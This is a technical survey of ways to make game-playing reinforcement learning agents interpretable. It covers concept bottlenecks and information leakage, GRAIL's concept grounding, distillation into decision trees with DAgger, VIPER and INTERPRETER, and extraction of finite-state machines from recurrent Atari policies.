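Some concepts are easy for a person to recognise but hard to write as a formula, such as whether an opponent is about to attack. A network can learn them from examples. Somebody marks each training image with the correct value of every concept, one part of the network learns to predict these values, and another part learns the task from the predictions. The combined objective is

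$$L = L_{task} + \lambda L_{concept},$$

where $L_{task}$ measures errors in the final output, $L_{concept}$ measures errors in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a game-playing agent, a training objective such as PPO's would take the place of $L_{task}$.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the task part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the concept part learns first, and the task part learns from its predictions. In joint training, both parts learn at once from the combined objective, so the task can influence what the concept part computes. This can improve performance, but it also rewards the network for encoding extra information in a concept if that information helps with the task.

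Labelling takes a lot of work. CUB, a collection of bird photographs used in much of this research, contains 11,788 images and 312 yes-or-no concepts, or nearly 3.7 million labels (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*). Games add another difficulty, because an agent reaches new situations as it improves. If the labelled frames come from random play in Seaquest, for example, few will probably show a submarine carrying six rescued divers.

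A hand-written program that reads the console's memory could label Atari frames automatically. The same program could also compute the concepts during play, so the main benefit of training on its labels would be an agent that can later work from pixels alone.

Delfosse and colleagues describe a 2023 project in which Renos Zabounidis and colleagues used concept bottlenecks in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Zabounidis and colleagues reported competitive performance, more stable training and a need for less experience. Their method also offered an optional "residual" layer, which carries information outside the named concepts. SCoBots deliberately have no such layer. If a concept is missing, the user is supposed to add a function for it.

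In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments with bird photographs, a model that identified species from only 22 concepts was right 47.6 percent of the time. Another model, with an unnamed channel of 500 additional values, was right 73.3 percent of the time and predicted the concepts almost equally well. However, a person inspecting the second model can interpret only 22 of the 522 values that determine its answer.

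If an Atari policy's concepts omit something important, such as the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man, the policy would probably play better with a channel that lets information bypass the concepts, but it would no longer have a true bottleneck.

### Concepts drafted by a language model

Even a simple word like "left" needs a different definition in each game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. In Kangaroo, a player "left of the ladder" should also be on the same platform as the ladder, since otherwise walking right does not lead to it. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, "left" is measured from the midpoint between the next two flags. Specifying how to compute a concept in a particular game is called grounding, which GRAIL is designed to learn.

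The method builds on BlendRL, which combines logic rules with a neural network and which a later section covers. A typical rule has the player move right if it is left of a ladder. In BlendRL, people write the function that decides how far the condition holds. GRAIL replaces it with a learned valuation function,

$$v\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{W},\ \frac{y_1-y_2}{H}\right) \in [0,1],$$

where $(x_1,y_1)$ is the player's position, $(x_2,y_2)$ is the position of the other object, and $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the screen. A result near 1 means that the concept applies.

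Suppose the screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the player is at (40, 100) and a ladder is at (120, 100). The function receives (−0.5, 0) and should return a value near 1. If the ladder were one platform higher, at (120, 52), the function would receive (−0.5, 0.23) and should return a value near 0. The function never receives the platforms' locations, so it has to represent "on the same platform" as a narrow range of vertical offsets.

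Each valuation function is a neural network with about 2,300 weights, which nobody can interpret directly. But it has only two inputs, so researchers can plot its output across the whole screen as a heat map. This makes it much easier to check than a network that takes in whole frames.

Reward alone does not tie a valuation function to its name. Shindo and colleagues warn that an agent could, for example, confuse "left" with "right". They therefore had a language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, write a short Python function for each concept. These functions, called proxies, give a generic version of the concept. During training, a penalty keeps the learned functions close to them:

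$$L_{CA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{r,c}\mathrm{BCE}\big(g^p_{r,c},\, v^p_{r,c}\big).$$

Here $P$ is the set of concepts, $g^p$ is the proxy for concept $p$, and $v^p$ is the learned function. The sum runs over a grid of $K \times K$ possible offsets. With $K = 49$, this means 2,401 comparisons per concept. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{BCE}(g,v) = -\,g\log v-(1-g)\log(1-v),$$

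which is smallest when the two values agree. If the proxy gives 1, a learned value of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a learned value of 0.1 costs about 2.3.

The full objective adds this penalty to BlendRL's own:

$$L = L_{BlendRL} + \left(1-\gamma\frac{t}{T}\right)c\,L_{CA},$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total number of steps. If $\gamma$ is 1, the penalty fades to nothing by the end of training, and if $\gamma$ is 0, it keeps its full strength.

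Shindo and colleagues train the agent in two stages because it cannot learn whether a rule is useful until the rule's concepts mean something, and the concepts receive feedback only through the rules. In the first stage, they remove all enemies, switch off the neural part of the policy and fix the rule weights. They then train the valuation functions for 10 million steps, rewarding only major achievements, such as reaching the top platform in Kangaroo. In the second stage, they freeze these functions, bring back the enemies, and train the neural part and the component that blends it with the rules for another 60 million steps.

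The table shows average returns from stage one.

| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o proxies, unrefined | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude proxies, unrefined | 910 | 559 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| No concepts (deep agent) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, the unrefined proxies did no better than a deep agent, while GRAIL did almost as well as the hand-written concepts. The heat maps suggest that the difference came from which parts of the screen the concepts covered. GPT-4o's version of "left of the ladder" covered almost the full width of a platform but too little of its height. Claude's covered nearly the whole height of the screen but stopped too close to the ladder. Refinement through play fixed both problems.

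The advantage varied by game. In Skiing, GPT-4o's unrefined proxies scored −5,171, slightly better than the −5,253 GRAIL scored after refining them. In Seaquest, concepts learned from reward alone did nearly as well as the hand-written ones, although nothing in their training tied them to their names. A good return therefore doesn't show that the concepts have their intended meanings. The comparison may slightly favour GRAIL, since the researchers tried four penalty strengths and reported the best result. The results for hand-written concepts come from the earlier BlendRL paper.

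In the full games, the version with the highest return did not complete the game's goal most often. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the top platform only 0.79 times per episode, against 3.48 times with hand-written concepts. In Seaquest, the hand-written version had the highest return, 4,706, but never completed a rescue of all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per episode. The neural part of the policy is active in this stage and can collect points in ways that have little to do with the concepts, so it is hard to tell how much of either result is due to the grounding.

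Playing well can also conflict with keeping a concept close to the ordinary meaning of its name. In Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as their concepts moved away from the proxies. Grounding is meant to produce some of this movement. In Skiing, the learned "left of the flag" came to mean "left of the flag and above it", because the skier has to steer before reaching the flag. This is sensible, but a reader who takes the name literally would misjudge when the rule applies.

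Other changes are mistakes. Some of the learned "left of the ladder" functions in Kangaroo responded to a ladder on a different platform. "On the ladder" was biased towards the top platform even for ladders further down, probably because reaching the top earned a large reward. Shindo and colleagues found that such errors typically occur when the penalty is too weak. The heat maps showed these errors even though the agents' returns were reasonable.

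GRAIL learns what concepts such as "left of the ladder" mean, but much of its policy still comes from other sources. OCAtari supplies the objects, a language model writes the rules, and the list of concepts is fixed before training. GRAIL therefore can't detect when a policy needs a concept that isn't on the list.

### How extra information gets into a concept

A concept can be accurate and still affect the action in ways its name does not suggest. In a hypothetical Pong policy, a network takes the whole screen as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the ball is above the player's paddle. The action selector chooses UP if the number is greater than 0.8, DOWN if it is less than 0.2, and otherwise keeps the paddle still.

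| Ball above the paddle? | Opponent's paddle | Concept value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 0.9 | UP |
| Yes | Low | 0.7 | Stay |
| No | High | 0.3 | Stay |
| No | Low | 0.1 | DOWN |

If a researcher counts every value above 0.5 as "yes", the concept is correct in all four cases. But when the ball is above the paddle, the player moves only if the opponent's paddle is high. The concept's value depends on the opponent's position as well as the ball's. This is leakage, which means that a concept passes on information its name does not cover.

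Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It requires each internal value to predict its concept, but does not forbid the value to contain anything else. In the extreme case, a value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. They measure leakage as

$$\frac{I(N;Z\mid C)}{H(N)},$$

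where $N$ is a fact that the concepts do not cover, $Z$ stands for the internal values and $C$ for the true concepts. $H(N)$ is the initial uncertainty about the fact. $I(N;Z\mid C)$ is how much of that uncertainty the internal values remove for someone who already knows the true concepts.

In the Pong example, let $N$ be whether the opponent's paddle is high or low, and suppose the four cases are equally common. The initial uncertainty about $N$ is one bit. If someone already knows that the ball is above the paddle, seeing whether the value is 0.9 or 0.7 removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 100 percent.

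Almudévar and colleagues estimated the leakage of task-relevant information in ordinary concept bottleneck models at 28.1 percent on one set of object images and 18.1 percent on another, but only 3.8 percent on CUB. On the second set of object images, the models also retained 20.6 percent of the information about a property unrelated to the task.

How much extra information a concept can leak depends on its input. A hand-written distance between two objects contains no information about a third, with a small exception for the zeros that Grandien and colleagues' agent uses for missing objects. GRAIL's valuation functions receive only the offset between two objects, so "left of the ladder" cannot encode a monkey's position. A network that computes its concepts from the whole frame can leak information about any object in it.

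Named concepts can also lead to bad decisions without leakage. For example, a tree might use the distance to the opponent's paddle in place of the distance to the ball. Anyone who reads the tree can see this shortcut, but leakage is harder to find because the rule looks correct.

### Testing a concept by overwriting it

A person can test a concept by overwriting its value, as in the earlier Pong frame, and checking which action the policy takes. This shows whether the concept has an effect, but it can miss leakage. In the leaky policy above, changing 0.9 to 0.1 turns UP into DOWN, as it should. To see the leak, the tester must also change something that the concept's name does not cover. With the ball still above the player's paddle, moving the opponent's paddle from high to low makes the player stop. This test is practical in Atari games because researchers can change an object's position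 in the emulator's memory and then run the policy on the altered frame.

Overwriting also requires choosing a number. In the example, 0.9 and 0.7 both mean "yes" but lead to different actions. According to Almudévar and colleagues, testers usually take the 5th and 95th percentiles of a concept's observed values to stand for "no" and "yes". In the example these would be 0.1 and 0.9, so the standard test would always produce DOWN and UP and leave the values in between untested.

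A larger test of this kind used the board game Go. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, trained agents on a small 7×7 board and sorted their internal representations of board positions into 64 clusters. A new policy then chose each move from the current cluster's number alone. For each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced that number with each of five alternatives in turn. The move changed in 69.4 percent of the 2,500 tests.

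Pravetz takes this as evidence that the clusters cause the agent's decisions. They clearly do, but this is largely a result of the design, because the policy has no other source of information about the board. The percentage measures how often different clusters lead to different moves, not whether a cluster corresponds to anything a Go player would recognise. The clusters have numbers instead of names. Repeating the sorting with another random seed produced noticeably different groups, so the clusters also depend partly on chance.

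To measure how much each cluster matters for winning, Pravetz also replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a given cluster was active. The most common cluster was active in 33 percent of positions, but disabling it lowered the win rate only from 100 to 90.6 percent. Disabling another, active in 15.4 percent of positions, lowered it to 51.8 percent. Testing only the concepts an agent uses most often could therefore miss the ones that matter most. An agent's win rate alone is less informative, because one of Pravetz's agents put every position into the same cluster and still won 98 percent of its games against the same opponent.

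The method failed on Atari. In Breakout, the deep agent earned 15.1 points per life and the cluster policy earned 0.3, no better than random play. Pravetz explains that two frames can look alike but require opposite actions because the ball is moving in different directions. The clusters didn't capture that movement, so the policy learned little more than how common each action was. SCoBots avoid this problem by computing velocity.

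### Is leakage always harmful?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to eliminate leakage. Almudévar and colleagues think that models should remove it. They add a third term to the training objective,

$$D_{KL}\big(p(z_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j\mid c_j)\big),$$

which measures how far the internal value $z_j$, computed from the image $x$, departs from what the true concept $c_j$ alone would predict. In the Pong example, this term would push 0.9 and 0.7 towards a single number for "yes". At its strongest setting, it removed all measured leakage on the two sets of object images.

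Removing the leakage lowered the models' accuracy from 99.9 to 24.9 percent on one of these sets and from 77.6 to 73.5 percent on CUB. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because the lost accuracy came from information outside the concepts. They also found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary model can increase its errors, because the correction also changes the leaked information.

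Espinosa Zarlenga objects that a list of concepts is almost never complete, so a model without leakage can be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means the unnamed part contains all the useful information the concepts lack. Localisation means the information about each concept stays in the part that a person overwrites, so that a correction changes what it should. To encourage benign leakage, he trains models to perform well when someone sets all the concepts to their true values.

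The bird model with 500 unnamed values, trained in this way, responded well to corrections and used the named concepts much as the restricted model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two restricted models trained from different random seeds. Without the additional training, the overlap was only 2.01, and models of this type hardly benefited from corrections.

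A few months later, Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga among them, showed that his two conditions are not enough. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_S$ is the expected error after the correction and $R_\varnothing$ is the expected error before it. They proved that this harm can be as large as one likes even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

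Correcting a concept can make a policy act worse if the model has learned to compensate for its own mistakes. Suppose a Pong policy often mispredicts whether the ball is above the paddle when the ball is near the edge of the screen, and an unnamed value encodes that the ball is near the edge. The action selector may learn to do the opposite of what the concept implies in those frames. If someone then corrects the concept but leaves the unnamed value unchanged, the selector still does the opposite, and the paddle moves the wrong way.

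Correcting some of the concepts can do harm even if correcting all of them helps. Verghese and colleagues tested this on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, making the corrections in 512 random orders. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's objective, correcting every concept reduced the average error. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the error rose above its starting level at some point along the way. This matters because a person will rarely check all 50 concepts. The researchers then added a penalty for every single correction that makes things worse,

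$$L_{mono} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the error with the concepts in $S$ corrected and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The share of orders with a harmful step fell to 51.4 percent, and the average size of the worst harm fell by 92.6 percent.

Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The concepts do leave out information relevant to the task, but they contain everything that such a model used, so a person can trace each decision, including the bad ones. A small unnamed channel may be worth having for someone who wants a readable agent that plays well, but it gives someone who wants to know why the agent acted as it did only part of the explanation.

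Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification, with some from artificial data, and it may not carry over to games. A classifier gives one answer per image, and a label shows whether it was right. An Atari agent's action changes the frames that follow, and there is usually no label for the correct action. A correction that looks harmless in one frame could lose the point a second later. Testing this would require overwriting the concept for whole episodes and comparing the returns.

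## Copying a trained agent into a tree or a state machine

Researchers can distil a trained agent into a decision tree to get a readable action selector. If the agent has an internal memory, they can also convert its network into a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a fixed action for each. Some of these trees and machines score as well as the original agent, but in several of the experiments below they make different decisions.

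### Why plain imitation drifts

The simplest method is to train a tree on a fixed record of the original agent's play. The agent plays some episodes, a program saves each situation with the action the agent took, and the tree learns to predict the action from the situation. If the tree picks a different action in 1 percent of the situations the agent meets, it will choose differently from the agent about ten times in an episode of 1,000 decisions. If these errors are independent, the chance of an episode without any is $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$, or about one in 23,000.

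A single departure from the agent's choices can lead to further errors because it may put the copy in a situation that the record does not contain. A good Pong agent, for instance, nearly always keeps its paddle close to the ball's path. If the copy moves the wrong way once and falls behind, it has no examples of how to catch up, so its next decisions are more likely to be wrong too.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage:

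$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

$J$ is a policy's expected total cost over an episode, with each decision costing between 0 and 1. The original agent is $\pi^*$, the copy is $\hat\pi$, $T$ is the number of decisions, and $\epsilon$ is the copy's error rate in situations the original agent meets. The square appears because the copy has $T$ chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil up to $T$ decisions. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 0.01 percent, the copy would make only 0.1 errors per episode if it stayed in situations the original agent meets, but the formula allows an extra cost of up to 100. Some problems reach this worst case, but in many games a player can recover from an error.

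### Labelling the copy's own states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The original agent plays, and a program records its situations and actions.
2. The copy learns from this record.
3. The copy plays. In every situation it reaches, the program asks the original agent what it would have done.
4. The program adds these answers to the record, and the copy learns again from all the data.
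5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the researchers keep the version that does best in a final check.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as ordinary imitation learning with an interactive loop for collecting data. The loop suits Atari well because a program can query a trained network millions of times, far more than a human teacher could answer before tiring.

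The limit for DAgger is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that a single copy could reach on the situations from all rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the length of the episode. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the original agent takes over straight afterwards. If the agent can usually repair the damage in a few steps, $u$ is small and the total cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. If one mistake can lose the whole game, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

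Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. Plain imitation of a human driver did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and hardly showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so a copy trained by plain imitation often got stuck right in front of one. Copies trained with DAgger reached such positions during training and eventually learned to get out of them.

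DAgger has a possible drawback when the aim is to explain the original agent. The copy may reach situations that never occur in the agent's own play, where the agent network's outputs can be close to arbitrary. A tree of limited size may then use some of its conditions to reproduce decisions the agent never makes when it plays.

### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAgger treats all errors alike, although most moments in Pong matter much less than the one just before the ball arrives. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore gave each state $s$ a weight,

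$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward the original agent can expect from its own choice and the second term is the value of the worst available action. Their algorithm, VIPER, which the SCoBots researchers also used for their trees, has five steps:

1. The original agent plays a few episodes, and a program records each state and the agent's action.
2. The program draws a new sample from the record, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
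3. CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one condition at a time, fits a tree to this sample.
4. The new tree plays a few episodes. The program adds the states it reaches to the record, along with the original agent's action in each.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the researchers keep the best tree.

Suppose the ball in Pong is moving away, and the values of UP, staying put and DOWN are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, which gives the state a weight of 0.02. Just before the ball arrives, the values might be 0.50, −0.40 and −0.50, for a weight of 1. VIPER would then sample the later state 50 times as often, so mistakes there would count more when CART fits the tree. If the original agent outputs only action probabilities, as with PPO, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of $Q$.

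The weight depends on the worst action, even if the tree is unlikely to choose it. For example, a state where UP and staying put are equally good but DOWN loses the point gets a high weight, even if the tree would only ever confuse the two good actions. VIPER is also a heuristic, because DAgger's guarantees require a kind of training objective that decision trees do not have.

VIPER's weighting favours return over fidelity. To justify it, Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor in which the original agent walks left and then turns down a side passage to collect a reward of $T$. A copy that always walks left agrees with the agent at every step except the turn, but earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees with the agent almost everywhere, but earns nearly $T$ from another reward at that end. VIPER's measure correctly ranks the second copy higher as a player, but that copy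 would be useless as an explanation of the agent.

### VIPER's Pong tree

For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to copy a DQN into a decision tree. The DQN reads pixels and wins every episode 21 to 0. The tree instead received quantities extracted from the images: the ball's position and velocity in both directions, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. The paper calls this a seven-dimensional state but lists eight quantities. After 80 rounds of 10 episodes each, VIPER produced a tree that also scored 21.

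The table shows the smallest tree that reached each return.

| Return in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 conditions and 385 leaves, far too many for a person to keep in mind. More than 600 of the nodes only raise the return from 20 to 21. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* points out that VIPER's trees are not the smallest that could perform as well.

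The researchers used a computer to calculate how far the inputs could shift in five random Pong states before the tree changed its action. This took under 3 seconds per state. For a comparable neural network, a leading checking tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states, with less precise results, and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

They also built a simplified Pong in which the player hits the ball against a wall. A 31-node tree and the original network it copied both got the maximum score in 50 test episodes. A program that searches for logical counterexamples then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss it, losing the game. The original network did not make this mistake. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one condition at the top, then proved that it could never lose.

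The Atari tree is also limited as an explanation because its input leaves out the opponent's paddle. If the original agent relied on that paddle, the tree would have to copy the agent's decisions using only the ball and the player's own paddle, and readers of the tree wouldn't know that the opponent's paddle had mattered.

### Tree programs short enough to edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents INTERPRETER, a method designed to produce much smaller trees. It collects data as DAgger or VIPER does, in 10 rounds of 10,000 steps, but caps the number of leaves. Each condition may test a single quantity or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. The method then translates the tree into Python if-else statements and merges redundant branches, so a person can read and edit the code.

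Allowing differences between values greatly increases the number of possible conditions. In Seaquest, the object list has 172 values, which form 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER therefore drops values that never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle. This reduces Seaquest's list to 54 values and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the program ran out of memory in some games.

The researchers tested eight Atari games with sticky actions, using OCAtari's object lists. Programs with as few as 16 nodes outscored the network they copied in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat it in six of the eight games. Trees without differences scored far below the networks, regardless of size. This confirms the point about relational concepts illustrated by the invented Pong example.

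Tennis was too hard for a single small program. The researchers split the game by whether the player was above or below the opponent, copied the network separately for each case, and joined the two 32-node programs with one extra condition. The combined program scored higher than single programs of 32 and 64 nodes.

The experiments also cast doubt on whether VIPER's weighting of states allows smaller trees. On the original Atari Pong, the weighting made no difference on average to how well a tree of a given size played. The researchers suggest several reasons, including inaccurate $Q$ values, the use of differences, and capping the number of leaves instead of the depth, as VIPER does. A tree that can test the difference in height directly may already handle the critical moments with few conditions, so the weighting has less to improve.

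Short programs are easy to change. In Seaquest, the network and its copy both failed to bring collected divers to the surface, since the game's rewards favour shooting enemies. The researchers added one line that sends the submarine up when a diver is present. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5 percent of episodes, up from 18.6 percent. A similar edit in Pong stopped the program from using the opponent's paddle, a shortcut discussed in a later section. These edits improve the program's play but lower its fidelity, because the network still has the fault.

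In a survey, 19 machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other readable methods. INTERPRETER scored highest on how clearly the policy showed which features matter and how it uses them, and on how easily people could check its reasons. These ratings are opinions, and people can find a policy clear without being able to predict what it will do.

Even a perfectly faithful program can be odd to read. INTERPRETER copied a human expert's rule for fertilising maize with 100 percent agreement, but one of the program's conditions subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. An Atari program could similarly subtract one object's vertical position from another's horizontal position.

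### A surrogate that only predicts

A copy can help explain an agent without playing the game. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain through a Surrogate Model*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) trained decision trees to predict the actions of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that takes pixels as input. These trees never control the game, so drift is not a problem and plain imitation is enough.

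Their trees use features extracted from the image without game-specific rules. A program takes the most common colour in each frame as the background and groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "sprites", each with a shape, a position and a velocity. This method splits multicoloured objects into several sprites and can merge separate objects. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so when they touch, the program treats them as a new kind of sprite.

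The researchers recorded 25 episodes per game, delaying the agent's first move by 0 to 24 steps. To measure agreement within these episodes, they trained the trees on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. They then tested the trees on five new episodes with delays of 25 to 29 steps. The table shows the percentage of decisions on which the tree and the agent agreed.

| Game | Same episodes | Same, sticky actions | New episodes | New, sticky actions |
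|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 95.7 | 91.2 | 95.7 | 66.9 |
| Atlantis | 89.5 | 81.6 | 96.2 | 90.0 |
| Boxing | 74.1 | 77.6 | 58.0 | 76.2 |
| Breakout | 92.3 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 96.3 |
| Demon Attack | 87.7 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 64.6 |
| Gopher | 93.5 | 84.6 | 98.1 | 83.4 |
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7 | 88.1 | 99.9 | 85.5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| Pong | 90.3 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| Q*bert | 97.5 | 91.8 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
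| Seaquest | 93.2 | 66.2 | 99.0 | 72.6 |
| Space Invaders | 78.9 | 78.0 | 99.5 | 65.3 |
| Star Gunner | 87.5 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 82.4 |

Agreement is high in most games, but the figures without sticky actions probably overstate how well the trees copy the agent. In Space Invaders, agreement rose from 78.9 to 99.5 percent on new episodes, which should be harder to predict. One possible reason is that the new episodes differ from the old ones only in the initial delay, so much of the play may repeat frames from the training data. With sticky actions, agreement on new Space Invaders episodes was only 65.3 percent. The two Asterix figures without sticky actions are identical, including their error margins, so one may be a copying mistake.

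In Pong, the trees agreed with the agent on 90 percent of decisions, so they differed on about 100 in every 1,000. Sieusahai and Guzdial did not use the trees to play the game, so nobody knows how much those differences matter. The trees may also be very large, because the software's default settings don't limit their size.

To test whether the trees use the same features as the agent, the researchers replaced the single tree with a group of 100 and altered the sprites that mattered most to the group's prediction. The agent changed its action in 72 percent of cases on average, ranging from 40.6 percent in Asterix to 94.6 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent relies on the same sprites. Altering other sprites by the same amount might have changed the agent's action just as often, so a comparison would strengthen the evidence.

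### Which network a tree explains

A tree can be faithful only to the network that labelled its training data. For VIPER's Pong tree and the trees of Sieusahai and Guzdial, that network is a deep agent that takes pixels as input. INTERPRETER's Atari trees seem to copy networks that take object lists as input, since the method queries the original network on the same states it gives the tree. Like the SCoBots trees, they therefore do not explain a separately trained deep agent.

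Suppose a deep agent scores 16 in Pong by following the ball, while a network that takes concepts as input scores 16 by following the opponent's paddle. A perfect copy of the second network would match the deep agent's score but misrepresent how the deep agent chooses its moves.

### Turning a recurrent agent into a state machine

A tree normally treats each decision separately, but some Atari agents use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next. At each step, the network computes features from the current frame and combines them with its memory to choose an action. The memory is a list of unnamed continuous numbers, so it is even harder to interpret than the frame.

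*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts trained recurrent agents into Moore machines in four steps. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation.

**Quantising.** The researchers run the trained agent, with some random moves for variety, and record its frame features and memory. They then train two autoencoders, one for each, in which every number in the compressed code must be −1, 0 or 1. The function before rounding is

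$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

which is flat around zero and so makes the value 0 easier to learn.

They insert both autoencoders into the network, so all information about the frame and the past passes through the codes. They then train the combined network further to match the original agent's action probabilities, because the autoencoders do not rebuild the values perfectly.

Extracting the table starts with running the new network and listing every memory code and observation code that occurs. A code of 64 numbers has $3^{64}$ possible values, but only a few hundred or a few thousand appear in play. Each memory code becomes a state, and the recorded transitions fill in the table.

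A standard algorithm minimises the state machine by merging interchangeable states. Two states are interchangeable if they have the same action and every observation leads from them to interchangeable states. Observations with identical effects are also merged.

On small artificial tasks where the correct machine was known, the method recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers then tested the method on six Atari games without sticky actions. The table shows the results for one of four code sizes.

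| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 2,621 | 14 | 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 1,888 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,235 | 1,625 | 12 | 29 |

The machines for Freeway and Bowling have only one observation, so they ignore the screen. The Freeway agent presses UP at every step. The Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop of moves, a pattern that is hard to notice by watching it play. In Pong, each observation leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the machine needs no memory.

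A copy can fail in rare situations, as happens in Breakout. After clearing the first set of bricks, the player must press the fire button to continue. The state machine never presses it, and the episode times out. This situation is so rare in the training data that the autoencoders did not learn to represent it well, although the agent must handle it to keep scoring.

A small state machine can still be hard to understand. The ten observations in Pong are unnamed codes, and a person has to look at the frames behind each one to guess what it stands for. Koul and colleagues did not attempt this for any of the Atari games.

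### Machines that can do without the screen

A group including two of the same researchers later found that minimising hides much of how a policy works. Minimising preserves the machine's actions but not any meaning its states may have had. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) show that one state of the minimal machine covers Ms. Pac-Man frames from the start, middle and end of the game. In one frame a ghost is close to the player, and in another no ghost is a threat.

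They therefore began with the full machine and simplified only its diagram. For example, they drew a long, unbranched chain of states as a single arrow. This left the decision points, the states where the next step depends on the observation. To see what a decision depended on, they compared two frames that led to different branches and computed how much each pixel contributed to the difference.

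In Pong, one machine had a single decision point that mattered, which it reached once per round before entering one of three loops of moves. The frames at that point were almost identical, but the ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and this difference determined which loop the machine entered. The important pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, which on their own would wrongly suggest that the agent was judging the ball's path.

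The researchers then tested whether such choices were necessary. They removed branches one at a time, starting with the least common at each decision point, sent the machine down the most common branch instead, and measured the score. If the score held up, they left the branch out. The table shows the results for the larger of two code sizes.

| Game | States | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
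|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
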